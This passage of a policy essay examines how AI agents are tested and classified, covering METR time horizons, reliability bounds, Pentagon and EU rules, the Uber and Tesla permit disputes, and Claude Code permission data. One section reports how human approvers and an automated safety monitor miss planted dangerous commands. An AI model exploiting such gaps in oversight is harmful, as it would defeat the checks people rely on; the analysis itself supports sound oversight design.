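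The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A horizon of 20 hours therefore wouldn't mean that an agent could safely work unattended for 20 hours. It also wouldn't mean that the agent had an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR ran GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A depot would need to know which of these groups its own tasks resembled.

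A 50% success rate is also far too low for many uses. If *β* were 1, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 5-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure a 99% horizon. In its note on the measure's limits, METR warns that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98% reliability, and that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon.

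The horizon also depends on the kind of work. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. Some of METR's November tests required judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation of an AI model. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Advising a commander may be more like these tasks than like debugging a program.

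METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend across models is more dependable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

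Agents can perform much worse at work than their time horizon suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

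Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal work. The exact ratio is doubtful, because Naam estimates the benchmark figure from a different capability index, and a task that needed one small hint presumably counts against OpenAI's agents. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason to test an agent on the buyer's own tasks.

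### What a clean test record proves

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The reason is simple arithmetic. If an agent fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*:

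| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about one time in 20. If the depot's agent passed 300 trials and then placed 1,000 orders a month, that result would be consistent with up to about ten bad orders a month. Ten errors a month may be acceptable for spare parts, but not for targets.

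One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Testers who fix the fault can't delete the failure and keep the other 299 results, because the fix may have changed how the agent handles those cases.

The trials must also be independent. If the depot runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it gets 300 results, but if the agent behaves the same way each time it runs a given scenario, those results provide no more evidence than 30 trials would. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that this is a real problem.

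The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 290 of the depot's 300 trials covered normal weeks and 10 covered a supplier failure. All 300 went well, so the overall bound is 1%. For supplier failures, the 10 successful trials give a bound of about 26%. For conditions that no trial included, such as a war, the record gives no bound.

### The Pentagon's testing rules

The testing section of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them. Testers must check the hardware and software, run realistic trials, analyse unanticipated "emergent" behaviour and carry out repeated rounds of cyber tests. The trials should show how the weapon performs against an enemy who adapts to it. The section doesn't specify a number of trials or a maximum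 failure rate.

After the first full operational trials, any change to the weapon must go through appropriate tests to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. These tests should also identify any new "operating state", the directive's term for a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status.

For example, a drone might have four states: searching, tracking, waiting for the operator and attacking. If an update adds a fifth, in which the drone circles after losing its target, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can direct testers to study how it behaves in that state. An update could instead let the drone go straight from tracking to attacking, bypassing the operator. This adds no new state, but it changes which states can follow which. Under the directive, such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

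This is a good rule for agents generally. Under a similar rule, the depot would have run new tests when it let the agent place orders instead of only proposing them, even with the same model. But a test of states and transitions can't detect that an officer has stopped reading the proposals, because the software works as before. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or "operational environment" that call for more testing. It is unclear whether a change in operators' habits would count.

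For civilian uses, the OMB memorandum's tests for high-impact AI apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a federal agency can't avoid them by describing a high-impact system as advisory.

### Capability sheets and lighter tests

CSIS would have buyers base their test plans on vendors' capability sheets. The brief includes no template, but a sheet for the depot's agent could lead to this plan:

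| Entry on the sheet | Test that follows |
|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | Accuracy and calibration on past data |
| Recommends orders to an officer | Reliance trial with planted errors |
| Places orders of up to £5,000 | Scenario tests, including side effects and stopping |
| Hands larger orders to an officer | Team trial, including a day with many handovers |
| Can email suppliers, which the depot doesn't need | Scenario tests, unless the depot removes the tool |

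CSIS also calls for "organizational uplift studies" of how a system affects the quality of decisions, their speed, and who is accountable for them. In its example, a supposedly simple planning assistant changes a staff's planning cycle, reduces debate about what to do, and leaves it unclear who is responsible for a flawed decision. Testing the assistant's plans would not reveal these effects.

The military could test how the assistant affects staff decisions by giving it to six headquarters and comparing them with six that work without it. Observers would count the options each staff seriously discussed, and ask officers afterwards who had been responsible for each decision. With only twelve headquarters, differences between commanders could easily hide the assistant's effect, so the two groups should swap halfway through. Even then, staffs that had used the assistant might not return to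 their old habits.

One can object that the lighter tests CSIS suggests for advisory tools reward vendors for choosing a modest label:

1. Testing costs vendors money and delays sales.
2. Many products can either advise or act, depending on a setting.
3. If advisory tools get lighter tests, a vendor saves money by presenting such a product as advisory.
4. So some agents that can act will get tests designed for tools that can't.

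CSIS warns that vendors who market powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants "sidestep scrutiny". Its capability sheets could help if buyers based the tests on every tool the product can reach, including those switched off by default. Testers would also have to check the sheet by trying to make the agent do things the vendor hadn't listed.

Even an accurately labeled system can get too little testing. A vendor could honestly describe a system that recommends targets as advisory if it has no tools for taking action, but its errors could still kill people. It would make more sense for the possible harm to determine how much testing a system gets, and for its class to determine what kind.

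Properly testing a system that gives advice doesn't necessarily take less effort than testing one that acts. The depot could run its ordering agent through 300 simulated weeks with little staff time, but a reliance trial with 300 decisions needs officers to make them. A careful test of a system that recommends targets could therefore take more effort than a test of an agent that buys spare parts on its own.

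## Inconsistent, strategic and outdated classifications

If the depot puts its agent in the wrong class, it will run the wrong tests. The agent can be misclassified because two officials read the same description differently, because a supplier prefers the label that avoids a review, or because the agent's job has changed since its classification was last checked.

### Whether people classify the same system alike

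*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a fairly large experiment on this from 2020, before most people had used a language model. The participants were 361 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. They read short descriptions of systems such as a ship's missile defence, a credit scorer and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, and made 1,831 classifications, each using one of four frameworks. Three of the frameworks covered only how autonomous a system was and how much impact it could have, while the fourth had nine questions.

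Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. With the best of the short frameworks, which divided autonomy into perception, decision and action, people rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. With the nine-question framework, they rated autonomy consistently for only one of seven systems, a program that predicts how drugs interact. For that program, 76% chose "medium", but the experts had chosen "low".

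This is discouraging for rules that depend on autonomy. The framework's "decision" level, where a person has to act on the output, is close to a decision-support tool, and its "action" level is close to an autonomous platform. People did agree more on autonomy ratings with these labels than with "high", "medium" and "low", but the framework with those vaguer labels also had longer definitions and a fourth level. A version with short definitions and the labels "significant", "some" and "minimal" produced about as much agreement on autonomy, so the shorter text may have helped more than the descriptive names.

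Eleven US government staff also took part. They rated 57% of impact levels and 29% of autonomy levels consistently. But only four to six of them classified each system, and small groups often agree by chance. If four people choose at random among three levels, at least three will pick the same one a third of the time. The 29% consistency on autonomy may therefore be no better than guessing.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this when two people rate the same items:

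*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Here *a* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 agents:

| | Second reviewer: tool | Second reviewer: platform |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: tool | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer: platform | 5 | 5 |

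The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 agents. But each calls 90% of the agents tools, so by chance they would both say "tool" 81% of the time and both say "platform" 1% of the time. Chance agreement, *c*, is therefore 82%, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate by a common convention. Of the 15 agents that at least one reviewer calls a platform, both reviewers agree on only five. If platforms need a safety case, whether the other ten get one depends on which reviewer classifies them.

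Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is reliable only when they rate many items. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters agreed exactly on five of seven governance mechanisms. Their kappa was 0.53, or 0.74 with a version that gave partial credit for near misses, and changing a single rating would have moved the 0.74 by about 0.13.

Two newer studies used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of raters. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement was feasible in various work tasks, with an alpha of 0.51. The researchers added reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, so initial agreement may have been lower. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), software developers' survey answers were sorted automatically by the level of AI autonomy each developer would accept. Two researchers checked the sorting,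 with an alpha of 0.93. Sorting written answers with a fixed scheme is probably easier than judging a system or a job, and it is also less like what an official has to do.

In the most recent test, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked only five AI ethics experts for the risk level of two open-source systems under the EU AI Act (*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*). All five classified a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk. For a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one couldn't tell. The researchers had picked the imaging tool because its class was contestable, so the split is weak evidence of how often experts disagree. The experts weren't lawyers, and they had already seen the answer "high-risk" from the software that the study was evaluating, which may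 have made them agree more.

The same study shows how kappa-like measures can mislead. The experts also scored 37 legal requirements that the software had written. 91% of pairs of experts fell on the same side of the pass mark for correctness, yet alpha was −0.13. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5, so there was little real variation for the experts to agree about, and some simply scored higher than others. An agency that measures agreement among its reviewers should publish the full table of answers as well as the kappa.

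### Unclear rules and thin descriptions

Reviewers can also disagree because the rule is unclear. In March 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems for ordinary business functions under the drafts. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but left the other 42 unresolved. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

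The uncertainty varied a lot between departments. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Some of the uncertainty came from the distinction between advice and action. The drafts listed systems that allocate tasks to workers, but appliedAI couldn't tell how allocating a task differed from recommending who should do it.

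These figures are outdated. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, the 2023 analysis didn't account for the exception in Article 6(3). One organisation also made all the classifications, so the review measured that organisation's uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. The organisation invited the EU's institutions to classify the unclear cases and see whether "different people agree with each other".

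The final text is still hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the Act. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, most often the one about which other EU product laws applied. Several of the 11 whom researchers watched answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Participants were also less confident about systems that had many functions or were still in development. Both descriptions fit a general-purpose agent, which gains a new function whenever someone connects another tool.

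Even a clear rule is no help if the description leaves out the facts it depends on. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide systems into five types:

- hand-coded systems, which follow rules that people wrote
- glass-box systems, which learn rules that experts can inspect
- black-box systems, which learn rules that experts can't inspect
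- general-purpose systems, such as large language models
- agentic systems

They then tried to classify the systems discussed in 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. Fifty papers (55%) described the system in too little detail to identify its type. In 31% of the papers, the introduction relied on a different type of system from the one studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. None of the papers studied an agentic system.

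The true rates could be higher, because second readers could remove criticisms, as they did with 20 of 148, but could not add any. There is no figure for how well two independent readers would have agreed. Still, specialists in public administration wrote these papers, and they had more space to describe a system than a register entry usually allows.

### Driver assistance in California

Companies sometimes gain from an ambiguous class, and California's rules for self-driving cars have produced two well-known examples.

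In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and permit holders had to report collisions and how often their drivers took over. Uber refused to apply for a permit. State law defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because a person monitored them all the time. It added that Tesla's customers used Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, without a permit.

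California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied that a car with autonomous technology needed a permit whether or not someone was monitoring it. Its testing rules required a trained driver in the seat, so Uber's reading would have exempted almost every car the permit was meant to cover. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, then got a California permit in March 2017.

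The DMV had the better argument about the rule's purpose, but Uber's comparison with Tesla was fair. Both cars could steer themselves while a person watched. The main difference was that Uber was testing a system that would eventually work without the person, and the definition barely expressed this.

A year later one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that Uber had done too little about complacency among its operators. A permit wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crash, but the operator's monitoring, which had supposedly made a permit unnecessary, failed.

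Tesla has kept its customers' cars outside the permit rules by classifying their software as Level 2 on the SAE scale. In letters to the DMV in 2020 and 2021, its lawyers said the feature for driving on city streets needed an attentive driver who was ready to take over, so it didn't make the car autonomous. This reading of the scale is sound, because the level depends on the role the maker designs for the driver, not on how rarely the driver intervenes. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the software is still Level 2 and the driver is responsible at all times.

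Tesla described the software differently to its customers, selling it as "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV accused the company of false advertising. Tesla replied that it told owners to supervise the car, and that the DMV had known about its product names for years without objecting. An administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to make changes. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the California DMV says that cars with these features cannot "operate as autonomous vehicles". The case against the advertising therefore relied on the same classification that exempts Tesla from the permit.

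In February 2026 the California DMV decided not to suspend Tesla's licences. According to its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and had earlier changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Tesla may not have lost much by dropping "Autopilot". Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January, which steered owners towards its paid software. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now calls that software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, though it is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

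The DMV corrected the system's name but did not change its class. A definition that depends on what a person is supposed to do gives the company a good deal of control over the class, because the company writes the instructions. A regulator can limit this control by comparing the company's filings with its advertisements. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act take this approach by counting marketing as evidence of a system's purpose. The comparison wouldn't catch a company that made equally modest claims in both.

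### When the class stops fitting

A classification can also become outdated even when nobody disputes the rule, and coding agents provide the best data on how this happens. Anthropic's research from early 2026 found that users auto-approved Claude Code's actions more often as they gained experience. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

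Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they seem to read some kinds of request more closely than others. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

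The experiment also included "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. People caught only six of those 116, so adding human review to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic has a stake in this result, because users who face fewer interruptions get more work from its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. But a lack of interest in someone else's code doesn't easily explain the drop during a session, unless the testers also lost interest as they went on. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmations but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands.

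On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Suppose a small firm had recorded Claude Code in July as a tool that acts only when a person approves. By September, its new sessions would have run without that approval unless an administrator had fixed the old mode in advance or a user had declined the new one. The July entry would then have been inaccurate, even though nobody at the firm had widened the agent's permissions.

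The new mode is also awkward to classify. A person may not see any of the agent's actions, though the software resumes asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Since the agent can finish most tasks without human input, it is an autonomous platform supervised by another machine.

### Four remedies

An organisation could classify a system by how people actually use it, by the most autonomous mode they could switch on, by the worst harm it could do, or afresh after every change of permission. There seems to be no published comparison of these approaches. The table applies each to cases where the existing label leads to too light a review:

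| Case | Actual use | Most autonomous mode | Worst consequence | After each permission change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The depot lets its agent place orders | Caught, once someone checks the logs | Caught from the start, if staff could already switch ordering on | Caught from the start, if a bad order could do enough harm | Caught |
| The officer stops reading proposals | Caught, if someone tests the officer | Missed, unless the agent could also order alone | Caught only if the harm alone requires a review | Missed |
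| A supplier changes the default mode | Caught late | Caught from the start | Depends on what the agent can reach | Caught only if suppliers' changes count |
| A targeting tool really does only advise | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A company says its self-driving test car is supervised | Missed, because someone does supervise it | Caught only if the regulator looks past the supervisor | Caught | Missed |

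**Actual use** is the most accurate basis for classification, but it takes the most work to assess. Logs show who approved an order and how quickly, but someone has to plant errors to learn whether approvers catch them. This method also can't classify a system that nobody has used yet, so it can't show whether a new one needs a review before it goes into service. The classification may also differ between two offices, or between the day shift and the night shift.

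Classifying by the **most autonomous mode** takes much less work, because a reviewer can usually find the answer in the settings. It also removes the incentive to ship a powerful product with its autonomy switched off. However, it puts many ordinary products in the top class. A company whose staff approve every action would face the same review as one whose staff approve nothing, so it would have less reason to keep the approvals. It could avoid the stricter review by having an administrator lock the autonomous mode off, which is a real safeguard and easy to verify.

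Classifying by **worst consequence** would have settled both Californian cases quickly, since a car that steers itself badly can kill someone whatever its level. It also has some experimental support, because Aiken's participants rated impact more consistently than autonomy. But people can agree on the wrong answer. In the same experiment, 64% thought that a program for checking the quality of face photographs posed a risk to fundamental rights, perhaps because they had heard so much about facial recognition. The worst outcome also depends partly on what reviewers can imagine, and a general-purpose agent with internet access could in principle do almost anything. The question is easier to answer if reviewers consider only what the agent's permissions allow, but they would still have to decide which kind of test to run.

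**Reclassifying after each change of permission** would have caught the original mistake at the depot. The Pentagon already requires a new senior review when a modification takes an autonomous weapon outside its earlier approval, and the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would work similarly. The workload depends on what counts as a change. If 50 units each changed one permission a month and every check took two hours, the checks would take 1,200 hours a year. If every click on "don't ask again" counted, no organisation could keep up. A workable rule might cover only changes, made by the organisation or its supplier, that let the agent do something new that is hard to undo, though it would still miss the officer who gradually stops reading.

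Most organisations would do better to combine the remedies than to choose one. The depot could decide how much review the agent needs from the worst harm the agent's permissions allow, and what kind of review from the most autonomous mode that staff can reach. It could reopen the file when someone adds a tool like the one for placing orders. Planting a few errors each month would be enough to check whether the officer was still reading, and would take perhaps an hour of someone's time.
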